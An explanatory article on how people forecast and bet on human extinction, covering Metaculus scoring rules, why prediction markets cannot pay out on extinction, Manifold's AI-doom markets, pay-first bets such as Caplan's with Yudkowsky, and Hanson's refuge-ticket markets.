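# Forecasting human extinction when no market can pay out

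## How do people bet on or forecast an event like human extinction?

Several websites and research groups collect estimates of how likely human extinction is. One is Metaculus, a website where people state probabilities for future events and earn scores for accuracy. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, a question posted by the user jzima (2017), opened on 12 November 2017 and accepts forecasts until 2 January 2100, when Metaculus expects to announce the answer. In November 2025 the page showed a 1% chance of extinction, based on forecasts from about 1,700 people.

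The forecast needs a definition of "human" because the category may be unclear by 2100. *Fixed typos* (NunoSempere, 2021), an update to a public collection of forecasts, reproduces the full text of the question of whether there will be zero living humans on Earth on 1 January 2100. A creature counts as human if it is biological and descends from the humans of around the year 2000 through an unbroken chain of live births from mothers, or if it could mate with those humans and produce viable offspring. Artificial intelligences do not count, nor do "ems" (computer emulations of human minds) or genetically engineered beings of another species that grew up in artificial wombs. The answer would therefore be Yes if uploaded minds remained but no biological people did, and No if even one family were still alive.

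### Prices as probabilities

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. An explainer from AIBM, the American Institute for Boys and Men, gives the example of a market on whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, will lower interest rates before the end of the year. A Yes share pays one dollar if it does and nothing otherwise, while a No share does the reverse. Since the two together always pay exactly one dollar, a Yes price of 30 cents goes with a No price of about 70 cents.

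People read the 30-cent price as a 30% chance because traders expect to profit when their own estimates differ from it. Someone who thinks a cut has a 40% chance values a Yes share at 40 cents on average, so buying at 30 cents brings an expected profit of 10 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is only 20% values a No share at 80 cents and can buy it for 70. Buying Yes shares pushes the Yes price up, buying No shares pushes it down, and the price settles where the two balance. If bad news about the economy makes a cut more likely, the first people to notice can buy Yes shares at the old price. They can hold each share in case it pays the dollar, or sell earlier at a profit once other traders' purchases have raised the price.

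US government bodies describe the prices in the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) says that observers commonly take a 60-cent Yes contract to mean a 60% chance, if the market is liquid, with plenty of people ready to buy and sell. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges in the United States, also treats prices as information about probability in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). It puts 2025 trading on CFTC-registered exchanges at more than $25 billion.

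Whose probability is it, though? The traders disagree, and there is only one price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out an answer for traders who are cautious in a particular way, in that each doubling of their wealth is worth the same to them. Such a trader buys this many Yes shares:

shares = wealth × (belief − price) / (price × (1 − price))

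For a trader with $100 and a belief of 40%, the formula gives an order to buy about 48 Yes shares at 30 cents each, costing roughly $14. For a trader with $100 and a belief of 20%, it gives an order to sell about 48 Yes shares. The two orders cancel, so the market price is 30 cents, which matches the 30% average of the two beliefs. With any number of traders, supply equals demand when the price equals the average belief, weighted by each trader's wealth.

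Other assumptions about traders give other results. The economist Charles Manski had considered traders who are indifferent to risk and bet all their money whenever the price differs from their belief. In that case, a price of 33 cents means only that about a third of the traders think the event is more than 33% likely. Wolfers and Zitzewitz regard this as an extreme case and find that the price is usually within about one percentage point of the mean belief when beliefs are not too widely spread. The gap is largest when the price is close to zero or one dollar. An error of one point is as large as the estimate itself for an event that most forecasters put at about 1%, though it hardly matters for a contract on interest rates.

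### Scores in place of prices

Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of trading shares. As the site's *FAQ* explains, they move a slider to the probability they believe, can change it until the question closes, and receive a score when the outcome is known. The rewards are mostly rankings and medals, with cash prizes in some tournaments. Gaia Dempsey, then chief executive of Metaculus, argued in 2023 that this makes the site a different kind of institution from a market, where one person's winnings are another's losses. She also argued that platforms like hers can forecast better than markets, though she had an obvious stake in the comparison.

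A trader who misjudges a probability loses money to somebody else. A forecasting platform has to reward honesty through its scoring formula instead, and some formulas fail to do this. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. This formula rewards exaggeration. The true chance of rolling a six on a fair die is about 17%, but a forecaster who says 17% earns 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% earns 0.80.

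A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters the best expected score when they state their true probability. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the formulas for the two in common use, the Brier score and the logarithmic score (log score). The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower Brier scores are better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better.

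A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance, and reports 80%, gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Given that belief, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The table repeats this calculation for other answers the forecaster might give. The last column shows the Metaculus Baseline score, a log score scaled so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100.

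| Stated forecast (true belief 80%) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected Baseline score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.170 | −0.526 | +24 |
| 80% | 0.160 | −0.500 | +28 |
| 90% | 0.170 | −0.545 | +21 |
| 99% | 0.196 | −0.929 | −34 |

In every column, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For the Brier score, a forecaster who believes *p* and reports *q* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term does not depend on *q*, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

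The Brier and log scores differ most on rare events. If one forecaster says 1%, another says 0.1%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.998, almost a tie, while their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Metaculus says it prefers the log score because of this sensitivity to probabilities below 10% or above 90%. But a forecast of 0% would earn a log score of minus infinity if the event occurred, so Metaculus accepts nothing below 0.1% or above 99.9% on a yes-or-no question. Somebody who puts extinction by 2100 at one in a million has to enter one in a thousand or not forecast at all.

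### Resolution and the headline figure

Resolving a question means declaring its outcome, which triggers payment on a market or scoring on a platform. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions. They can resolve a yes-or-no question as Yes or No, as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or as Annulled if the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't cover them. For example, Metaculus resolved a question on whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022 as Ambiguous, because some had probably entered but there was no clear evidence of how many. Nobody receives a score on an Ambiguous or Annulled question.

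Until a question resolves, Metaculus shows the public a community prediction, which is the median (middle value) of users' latest forecasts, with more recent forecasts given more weight. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 50%, the median is 1% and the mean (average) is 10.7%. If the last person lowers their answer to 5%, the mean drops to 1.7% but the median stays at 1%. On the actual extinction question, NunoSempere recorded a median of 1% and a mean of 7% in March 2021.

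A market price is roughly a mean weighted by money, while the Metaculus headline forecast is a median weighted by recency, which complicates comparisons between the two. If the same five people traded with equal wealth under the assumptions of Wolfers and Zitzewitz, the market price would be about 11 cents, but their community prediction on Metaculus would be near 1%.

Old forecasts also take years to expire on a question this long. By default, a Metaculus forecast lapses after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it, which is about eight years for a question that runs for 82 years.

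### Extinction and its neighbours

Forecasts of human extinction often define it differently. Metaculus defines it as zero living humans. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 to compare the views of experts and practised forecasters, defined it as fewer than 5,000. The looser definition includes every case that meets the strict one, so a consistent forecaster cannot give it a lower probability for the same date.

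The Ragnarök questions, a Metaculus series on global disasters, define near extinction as a fall in population of at least 95% within 25 years, beginning with a catastrophe. From a population of eight billion, that could leave as many as 400 million people alive.

In the tournament, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, or over 800 million people today. No event in recorded history may have met this threshold. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, compares it with the Black Death and the conquests of Genghis Khan, which each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over a few decades.

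Existential catastrophe is the broadest term in one respect, because it need not kill anyone. *Forecasting Thread Existential Risk*, an online discussion that invited readers to post their own probabilities, defined it as a catastrophe that causes extinction or destroys humanity's long-term potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny could meet that definition even if the population survived. Someone can therefore consistently give 1% to extinction and 10% to existential catastrophe, and a reader who compares one person's figure for extinction with another's for existential catastrophe learns little about whether they disagree.

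### Someone to learn the answer

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms both rely on people still being alive after the event. A trader buys an underpriced Yes share because an exchange will later determine what happened and pay the trader a dollar they can spend. A forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely reports 80% because an administrator will later resolve the question and the forecaster will care about the score.

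A 2100 deadline weakens this arrangement even if humanity is flourishing. A participant in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, another online discussion, thought it "virtually certain" that by then any given user will be dead, Metaculus will be gone, or its points will no longer matter to that user. Extinction would leave no administrators or forecasters. According to the text that NunoSempere copied, Metaculus points "won't be very valuable anymore" after extinction, and checking that no humans remain would be practically impossible. The text includes a request to set this aside and "to predict in good faith".

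## Why can a market not put a price on extinction?

In a market on human extinction, nobody can collect on a correct bet that it will happen, so Yes shares are worthless however likely extinction is. A separate problem is that people who correctly bet against extinction may wait decades for a small profit, which mainly discourages them from buying No shares. The wait would have the same effect in a market on a harmless event with an equally distant deadline.

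### The missing payout

Suppose a trader is considering a Yes share on some event E at a price of *p* dollars. Let X stand for humanity dying out before the exchange pays. In the simplest model, the trader ignores every future in which X happens, since money makes no difference to the dead. In the remaining futures, the share gains 1 − *p* dollars if E happens and loses *p* dollars if it does not. The trader breaks even when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

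P(E and not X) × (1 − *p*) = P(not E and not X) × *p*

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = P(E and not X) / P(not X) = P(E given not X)

So the trader should pay a price equal to the probability E would have if survival were certain. For an interest-rate cut next month, that is practically the same as the ordinary probability. But if E is extinction, it cannot happen in any future where the trader survives, so the break-even price is zero. Someone who thinks extinction has a 90% chance and someone who puts it at one in a million would both value the Yes share at zero, so their disagreement has no effect on the price.

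This model treats extinction as if it cancelled the bet. In reality the trader pays for the share at the start, and could have spent the money on something enjoyable before the end. If the trader counts the stake as a cost in every future, a Yes share on extinction is still worth nothing, because it never pays anyone. A No share pays a dollar if humanity survives, so its value today is

value of No = P(not X) × *d*

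where *d* is the time discount, meaning the present value of a dollar that is certain to arrive on the payment date. For a trader who sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and discounts the future at 3% a year, *d* is about 0.74 and the No share is worth about 67 cents.

The two shares together are then worth 67 cents, but they cost a dollar. *Positions & Tokens*, part of the documentation for Polymarket, a large real-money exchange, explains that a full dollar of locked collateral backs every pair of Yes and No shares. If a No buyer contributes at most 67 cents, someone else has to contribute at least 33 cents for a Yes share that can never pay, so traders who all reason this way will not trade.

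An enthusiast might still buy Yes shares at 20 cents, perhaps to make a point. The other traders would have no reason to correct the price, because a No share would cost them 80 cents and be worth only 67, and a Yes share would be worth nothing to them. The Yes price could stay anywhere between zero and 33 cents without offering them a profit. In general, the range runs from zero to 1 − P(not X) × *d*, so it widens as extinction becomes more likely or payment more distant.

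A Yes holder could also profit by reselling at a higher price before extinction. But the next buyer couldn't collect a payout either, so the profit depends on finding people who will buy for some other reason. Some contracts settle early so that traders can bet on changes in opinion.

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* gives a reason to doubt that the market price would be accurate even if a few people survived and could collect their winnings. People who greatly overestimate the risk of a catastrophe and bet on it gradually lose money while it doesn't happen, whereas people who underestimate the risk lose nothing until it does. In the model of Wolfers and Zitzewitz, the market price is an average of traders' beliefs weighted by their wealth. Years of betting would therefore move the price towards the optimists' beliefs, even if the optimists were wrong.

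### Events that make extinction more or less likely

The missing payout also affects markets on events that are merely correlated with extinction, such as wars and pandemics. The break-even price is still P(E given not X), and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, turns this into a more convenient form:

price = P(E) × (1 − P(X given E)) / (1 − P(X))

Suppose humanity dies out if a fair die shows 1, and a contract pays a dollar if it shows 4, 5 or 6. The probability of the contract paying, P(E), is 0.5, the probability of extinction, P(X), is 1/6, and P(X given E) is zero, so the price is 0.5 / (5/6), or 60 cents. This is because only five faces of the die leave anyone alive, and the contract pays on three of them. Someone who read the price as a probability would conclude that the contract had a 60% chance of paying, when the chance is 50%.

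The error goes in the other direction when the event makes extinction more likely. One example is *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, a market on Manifold, a website where people trade with a play currency called mana. The market requires the deaths to happen within three months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers extinction from AI highly likely, commented that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. He therefore thought the market was about a narrower and unlikely case in which AI kills half a billion people and Manifold keeps working.

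Suppose a trader puts the chance of such an event at 5% and believes that everyone would die in four-fifths of those cases. If there is no other route to extinction, P(X) is 4% and P(X given E) is 80%. The formula then gives a break-even price of 0.05 × 0.2 / 0.96, or about one cent. The trader would therefore sell Yes shares at two cents, despite believing the event has a 5% chance of happening.

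Catastrophes that leave most people alive can cause a milder version of the same problem, because money may lose its usefulness. A contract on nuclear war pays in dollars at a time when dollars may buy very little. If a dollar after the event is worth *v* times as much to the trader as a dollar without it, the break-even price becomes

price = P(E) × *v* / (P(E) × *v* + P(not E))

With a 10% chance of war and *v* equal to one half, the price is about 5.3 cents. Extinction is the limiting case where *v* is zero. The multiplier *v* differs between people, since a trader in Australia might expect local shops and banks to survive a war that destroyed those in Washington. It can also be greater than one. People buy fire insurance at worse than fair odds because they will need money more after a fire.

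The possibility of extinction probably causes only a small bias in the prices of ordinary contracts that last a year or so. Suppose the chance of extinction before payment is 3%, which is far above what most forecasters say for a single year, and that the event on the contract would rule extinction out completely. A contract with a true probability of 50% would then sell for 51.5 cents instead of 50. To profit from the difference, a trader would need to know how the event changes the risk of extinction, and it can be unclear whether the event raises or lowers that risk. For example, a new AI safety law could be a sign that governments are being careful, or that something has frightened them.

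The formula also depends on when people die. Suppose a president can press a button that launches every nuclear missile three weeks later, and a contract pays as soon as the president presses it. The money would still matter to winners and losers for those three weeks. The right price is then the ordinary probability that the president presses the button, even if pressing it makes extinction nearly certain.

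The locked-up stake is another limit. In the die example, a trader who counts the stake as a cost in every future values the Yes share at 50 cents, because three of the six faces pay. The No share pays on a 2 or a 3, so it is worth 33 cents. This trader would buy Yes below 50 cents, buy No when Yes was above 67 cents, and do nothing in between. The price could be 60 cents, but it could also be 52 or 65. Borrowing the stake would bring back the simple model if the lender expected repayment only after the contract paid, because the trader would then repay the loan only in futures where somebody was alive to receive it.

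### The cost of waiting

At an interest rate of 3% a year, a dollar that arrives at the start of 2100 is worth about 12 cents in late 2026. Suppose a Yes share on extinction by 2100 costs five cents, but a trader is confident that the true chance is 1%. The trader can try to profit from the error by buying No shares at 95 cents. If humanity survives, each share earns five cents over 73 years, or about 0.07% a year. The same 95 cents invested at 3% would grow to more than eight dollars.

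For this trader, a No share is worth only 11 cents today, which is a 99% chance of a dollar multiplied by the time discount. Buying No and holding it to 2100 is worthwhile only if the Yes price is above roughly 89 cents. If Yes traded at 40 or 70 cents, the trader would think the price absurdly high but would still not gain enough from correcting it.

Waiting for a market to resolve costs more for people who bet against an unlikely event than for people who bet on it. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) points out that at a Yes price of 20 cents, a Yes buyer commits 20 cents and a No buyer commits 80, so the No buyer gives up four times as much interest. As a result, markets systematically overprice unlikely events and underprice likely ones. Prices are reasonably accurate near expiry but significantly biased when the event is far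 away. Extinction by 2100 is distant and most forecasters consider it unlikely, so a market would tend to overprice it.

Real-money markets show the effect over much shorter periods. In June 2024, Polymarket's price implied a 6.5% chance that the Democrats would win Kentucky in that year's presidential election. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, an essay on why nearly impossible events trade at several cents, puts the actual chance at about 1%. Traders were passing up a fairly safe return of about 16% a year, which the essay attributes to their wanting to keep cash available for other bets during the election.

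The essay takes its title from another Polymarket contract. People wagered about $3.3 million on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, and the No side gained 5.5% over the year, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). That gain implies a No price of just under 95 cents and a Yes price of just over five. Taken literally as a probability, the Yes price for the Second Coming within one year was higher than Metaculus users' forecast for human extinction by 2100. Some Yes buyers may have been sincere, but the cost of tying up money for a year can explain most of a five-cent price even if none were.

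Contracts with nearly certain outcomes tend to sell further below a dollar when payment is further away, which looks like a forecasting error that gets worse with distance. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) estimates that roughly 48% to 88% of this trend disappears after an adjustment for the delay. Traders may therefore know the right probability and still not correct the price.

### Interest and loans on long bets

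An exchange can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest on the money in open bets. In early December 2026, Kalshi, a real-money US exchange, was paying 3.5% a year on both cash and open positions, including the collateral behind them. Only users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250 are eligible, and Kalshi can change the rate at any time.

Polymarket offers a "holding reward" of 4% a year, but only in certain markets. In March 2026, Polymarket's *What are we doing?* listed only political markets as eligible, covering American elections, a possible ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, and whether leaders such as Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping would leave office before 2027. The most distant events listed were the 2028 US elections. Polymarket pays the reward out of its own treasury and reserves the right to limit the total.

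Suppose Kalshi listed extinction by 2100 at five cents and kept its present rules for 73 years. A No buyer would receive 3.5% a year in interest plus 0.07% from the bet, while somebody who left the money in cash would receive only the interest. Correcting the price would no longer mean giving up interest, but it would earn only an extra 0.07% a year, and the buyer would have to trust that Kalshi will still exist in 2100.

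Skilled traders can also earn more elsewhere than they would from interest. *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026), a post by a Manifold user, argues that interest compensates people for not owning bonds but not for missing other profitable bets. Someone who expects to earn 15% a year from short-term markets still loses by moving money into a long-term one that pays 3.5%.

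Interest does not make up for the missing payout. A Yes buyer at Kalshi would earn the same interest as someone holding cash, but would always lose the stake, either because humanity survived or because nobody was left to pay.

Even if interest cancelled the time discount completely (*d* = 1), the market would be lopsided. A No share would be worth P(not X) to a trader who counts the stake as a cost, so that trader would buy No whenever the Yes price was higher than their estimate of the chance of extinction. Nobody would have a matching reason to buy Yes when its price was too low. The price would therefore end up at or below the estimate of the most optimistic trader with enough money to move it, and more pessimistic traders would have no influence.

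Manifold has relied more on loans, which let a trader borrow back part of an open bet each day and use the mana elsewhere. The daily amount was once 4% of the position but fell to 1.5% and then 1% by January 2026, according to a user's comment on *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026). At 1% a day, a trader borrows back the equivalent of the whole stake in about 100 days, even if the market will not resolve for 50 years.

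Manifold limits how much a user can borrow, which puts distant markets at a disadvantage. Its *New financial system* (2026), announced on 10 January, capped a user's total loans at 100% of net worth and loans on any one market at 5%. A loan on a 50-year bet could therefore take up borrowing capacity for 50 years. One user replied that the better strategy under these rules was to borrow for short-term markets, where profits arrive sooner and the trader can reuse the capacity.

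The announcement also introduced extra loans at 0.03% a day, which compounds to about 11.6% a year. That is far too expensive for a bet that earns a fraction of a percent. Manifold also briefly paid 5% annual interest on positions, but withdrew it, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the payments. If anyone can create a market with an obvious answer, anyone can bet on that answer and collect interest with little risk. Kalshi avoids this problem by choosing its own markets.

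Some Manifold users doubt that the arithmetic is what keeps people out of distant markets. One, replying to *Margin loans are good*, argued that most people are not very sensitive to small differences in expected profit. This user thought distant markets were unpopular mainly because they give no feedback or reward for years, and wondered whether Manifold would still exist in 2029. If this user is right about the delay, even a generous interest rate would attract few traders to a question about 2100.

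### Manifold's extinction markets

In 2025, neither Kalshi nor Polymarket had a market on whether humanity would go extinct by a particular date. Manifold has many, because its users can create markets on almost anything and nobody risks real money.

One of these markets is about whether any human, by the Metaculus definition, will be alive on 1 January 2030. A Manifold user called jack commented that the question should resolve Yes if everyone died, but that he could not promise anyone would be able to resolve it. He found one case in which Yes holders might collect. If every person had become a computer upload, no biological humans would remain, and the uploads could claim their mana if Manifold still existed. By the break-even formula, a trader interested only in the payout should therefore price this market at roughly the chance of mass uploading by 2030.

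The same user thought that incentives, usually a strength of prediction markets, are a weakness here because they reward something other than accuracy. A trader who wants more mana should buy No or not trade. If everyone did this, the Yes price would be close to zero or there would be no trading.

Actual prices are well above zero. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of forecasts from around early 2025, recorded a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 in an ordinary market created by Martin Randall. Yudkowsky's market on the same question, which he designed to close before the deadline, stood at 13%. The missing payout in Randall's market might explain part of the difference. But people who share Yudkowsky's views may also be more likely to find and trade in his market, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the incentives.

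The same comparison found prices of 12% to 13% for AI wiping out humanity before 2060, before 2080, before 2100 and before 2150. It interprets this as a sign that traders expect little danger between 2060 and 2150. That may be right, but the prices would look just as flat if traders held very different views about the 22nd century and had no reason to act on them. Somebody who thought the 2150 price should be 5% could earn only about 0.1% a year by buying No at 87 cents, and somebody who thought it should be 40% could never collect on Yes. Other markets, with dates up to the year 3000, had attracted very few traders.

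By June 2026, the market on AI wiping out humanity before 2100 stood at 14% with 814 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of one user's markets. In November 2025, Metaculus had shown a 1% chance of extinction from any cause before 2100. Extinction by AI cannot be more likely than extinction from any cause, so no one could consistently hold both estimates.

This gap could have several causes. The two sites have different users, and the Metaculus figure is a median, which a few very high estimates barely affect. Traders on Manifold also have little incentive to bring down a high Yes price, since a No share bought at 86 cents would earn about 0.2% a year until 2100.

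People who create and trade these markets tend to describe them as opinion polls. In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, Scrooge McDuck, who created a series of Manifold markets on smaller AI disasters, in effect calls the extinction prices "not very informative" because Yes holders can win mana only if they are dead, and No holders can get better annual returns elsewhere. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* listed several markets on how AI might kill everyone and which company would be responsible. A reader replied that they "effectively serve as mana-weighted polls" because Yes holders cannot benefit.

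A poll weighted by mana can still contain information. Losing play money matters very little, so a person who is worried about extinction may buy Yes just to express that worry, much as a Metaculus user might answer in good faith. But the weighting is strange, because people who have won mana on elections and sports have more influence on the extinction estimate. The main reason to prefer a market to a survey is that traders can profit by correcting a wrong price, and here they cannot.

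### Asking the survivors

Some Manifold users have tried to restore the payout by asking a different question. The market *If humanity survives to 2100* will be settled by a poll in that year. Its creator plans to ask philosophers, superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments), AI professionals and perhaps superintelligences. They will say what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. Traders who correctly expect a high answer can collect, since the poll takes place only if somebody survives. In September 2025 the market stood at 38%, with 17 traders.

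One trader objected that the hindsight bias would be enormous. The experts will know that humanity survived, and it is hard to judge a past danger fairly when the harm never happened. The objection is especially serious if advanced AI really is deadly, because the only experts who could answer would live in a world that had never built it, and they might not see why people had worried. Another trader replied that people have estimated the danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the nuclear standoff of 1962, without enormous hindsight bias.

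Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign* to our survival is designed to remove survivorship bias mathematically. In 2100, experts will describe the chance of survival from 2024 to 2100 with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. Its two parameters are alpha and beta, and its average is alpha / (alpha + beta). Each observed success adds one to alpha, and each observed failure adds one to beta. The experts will have observed one success, their own survival, so the market's creator will subtract one from their alpha. If they report an alpha of 11 and a beta of 2, the corrected alpha is 10, which implies a survival chance of 10/12, or about 83%.

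The subtraction removes only the fact of survival. Experts in 2100 will also know which technologies people built, which wars they avoided and how close they came to disaster, and no fixed correction can remove all of that. Traders would also still have to wait until 2100 for their mana, and the market had three traders in May 2026.

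## Can a bet on extinction be settled before the end?

A bet on extinction can reward both sides if the person who expects extinction receives money now and repays a larger sum later only if humanity survives. People have made several bets like this. Others have looked for signs of extinction risk in the prices of tickets to disaster shelters, in interest rates, and in bets on later forecasts or smaller disasters. All of these give people some reward before extinction, but each price also depends on things other than the probability of extinction.

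### Paying the pessimist first

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017, paying him $100 upfront. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth on that date. The debt and the winnings pass to heirs, so neither man's death settles the bet.

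In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that Greg Colbourn had accepted the same terms and deadline, by then less than four years away. Colbourn had already made a larger bet in 2024 with Vasco Grilo, who wanted to raise more money for animal charities. Grilo sent 10,000 euros to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, he owes twice that amount, adjusted for US inflation.

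| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if humanity survives, before inflation | Deadline | Equivalent interest rate above inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 | 5.5% a year |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 | About 21% a year |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | About 19% a year |

Suppose Colbourn gives extinction before 2030 a probability of *q*. He receives $250 from Caplan now, and his expected repayment is $500 × (1 − *q*). Ignoring interest, he breaks even when *q* is 50%. If he discounts the future at 3% a year, the later repayment counts for slightly less, and the break-even probability falls to about 44%.

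This seems to show that anyone who accepts the bet thinks extinction is about as likely as not. But Colbourn could also get $250 from an ordinary loan, which would go unpaid too if everyone died. Over four years, the two expected repayments are

bet: (1 − *q*) × $500

loan at interest rate *r*: (1 − *q*) × $250 × (1 + *r*)⁴

The factor (1 − *q*) appears in both costs, so it doesn't affect which is lower. The bet is a loan at about 19% a year above inflation, the rate at which money doubles in four years. If Colbourn could borrow at 10% above inflation, he would owe $366 in 2030 instead of $500, so he should prefer that loan to the bet even if he were 99% sure of extinction. Someone who could otherwise borrow only at 25% might take the bet even if they thought extinction very unlikely.

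If Caplan invested the $250 at 3% above inflation, he would have about $281 in 2030, and extinction would make that money useless to him too. He called the 2017 bet "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%".

Commenters made this objection to Colbourn's bet with Grilo, arguing that Colbourn could have borrowed the money more cheaply or donated his own. He replied that banks had refused to lend to him, despite his assets, because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at around 10%, but the rate might rise above 15% and he could lose the collateral. A pessimist's willingness to pay 19% or 21% is evidence about *q* if they have used up all cheaper credit, but it is weaker evidence if they can still borrow at 10% or 15%.

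Colbourn bet mainly for publicity. He wanted to show he was serious about the danger, and he thought a small bet would attract less attention. He also believed that 10,000 euros given to PauseAI in 2024 would do more good than twice as much at the end of 2027, since the earlier donation might help prevent extinction. One commenter complained that bets made for attention are worse evidence of what people believe, because the attention can compensate for a financial loss. Yudkowsky also had a motive besides the money. The terms of his bet required Caplan to mention that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets in order to keep the world from being destroyed.

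The optimist risks the pessimist not paying. Grilo expected shares to return 5% a year above inflation, so he needed at least a 60% chance of repayment for the bet to do better. He put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year, so nearly all his uncertainty was about Colbourn's honesty and finances.

Collateral would reduce the risk that the pessimist doesn't repay, but it can defeat the purpose of the bet. A pessimist who locks away $500 has less to spend before the end than someone who never bet. A house could be better collateral, because the owner can live in it until the deadline, but Colbourn had heard that such a contract would probably be unenforceable.

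### Tickets to a refuge

In *Refuge Markets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a market in tickets to a shelter, which people would want more as disaster approached. The shelter, perhaps in a mine with years of food and power, could survive many kinds of disaster. Forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs would live there at any time. The organisers would sell tickets for the amateur places years ahead, and holders could resell them. A trader who thought the danger was rising could buy tickets and sell them at a profit before anything happened, and the final buyer would get a place in the shelter.

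The price of a refuge ticket would also depend on interest rates, wealth and the local economy. Hanson therefore suggested pairing each refuge with a resort that is equally spartan but offers little protection. His example in Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* is a cheap hotel near an airport with a refuge dug underneath. The number of resort tickets people have to give up for one refuge ticket would indicate the danger.

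Suppose a week in either the refuge or the resort is worth $500 to a typical buyer if no disaster happens, and that the buyer would pay $5 million to be inside the refuge when one does. If the chance that the refuge saves the buyer's life that week is one in 10,000, the protection is worth another $500, so a refuge ticket costs as much as two resort tickets. But the ratio would also be two if the chance were one in 1,000 and the buyer valued survival at only $500,000, perhaps because life after the disaster would be miserable. Nobody can therefore infer the probability from the ratio without knowing how much buyers value survival. A reader of Hanson's post objected similarly that the price reflects "the world ending plus a lot of other stuff".

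Hanson thought the tickets would be most useful for comparing policies. Suppose a government is considering a geo-engineering programme, which would alter the climate deliberately. The organisers could sell some tickets that are valid only if the programme begins and others that are valid only if it doesn't. If a refuge ticket costs two resort tickets with the programme and three without it, the protection costs one extra resort ticket with the programme and two without it. This would suggest that the programme halves the danger, and nobody needs to know the value of survival as long as it is the same in both cases. But the prices could also reflect news about the climate, because a government might begin geo-engineering only after learning that the climate was in good enough shape to experiment with, or in bad enough shape to need it.

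Buyers would also have to believe that the refuge will let them in. One reader predicted that people in power would confiscate the tickets if the United States and Russia were about to break off diplomatic relations. Hanson answered that the prices would work as long as there was a substantial chance that the administrators would honour valid tickets. Confiscation would distort a comparison between policies only if it were more likely under one policy than the other. This is a reasonable defence of the comparisons, but the possibility of confiscation would still lower the ratio and make the world look safer than it is.

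Ticket sales would not pay for the scheme. Hanson estimated that a $2 million shelter could hold 36 people for four years, or just under $14,000 per person per year. He expected others to subsidise the scheme for the information it would provide and the improved chance of human survival.

Fox, in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, points out that refuge tickets matter only in disasters where shelters help, holders have time to reach them, and people still respect the tickets. This severely limits their use for forecasting extinction. The possibility of a disaster that would also kill the people inside the refuge adds nothing to a ticket's price, and if those people survive, humanity isn't extinct. Ticket prices could therefore reflect the risk of a pandemic or nuclear war that kills nearly everyone, but someone who expects AI to kill everyone would pay no extra for a ticket.

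### Interest rates as a signal

Every ordinary loan is a small pay-first bet, since the lender gives up money now and gets it back only if the world survives. The probability of extinction cancels out when one borrower compares two loans, but not when everybody's expectations change at once. If most people expected the world to end soon, many would want to borrow and spend, few would want to lend, and interest rates would rise. The reward is extra spending before extinction, so nobody would have to collect a payment afterward.

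Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, applied this reasoning to AI. They use real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting expected inflation, and begin with a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g* / *σ*

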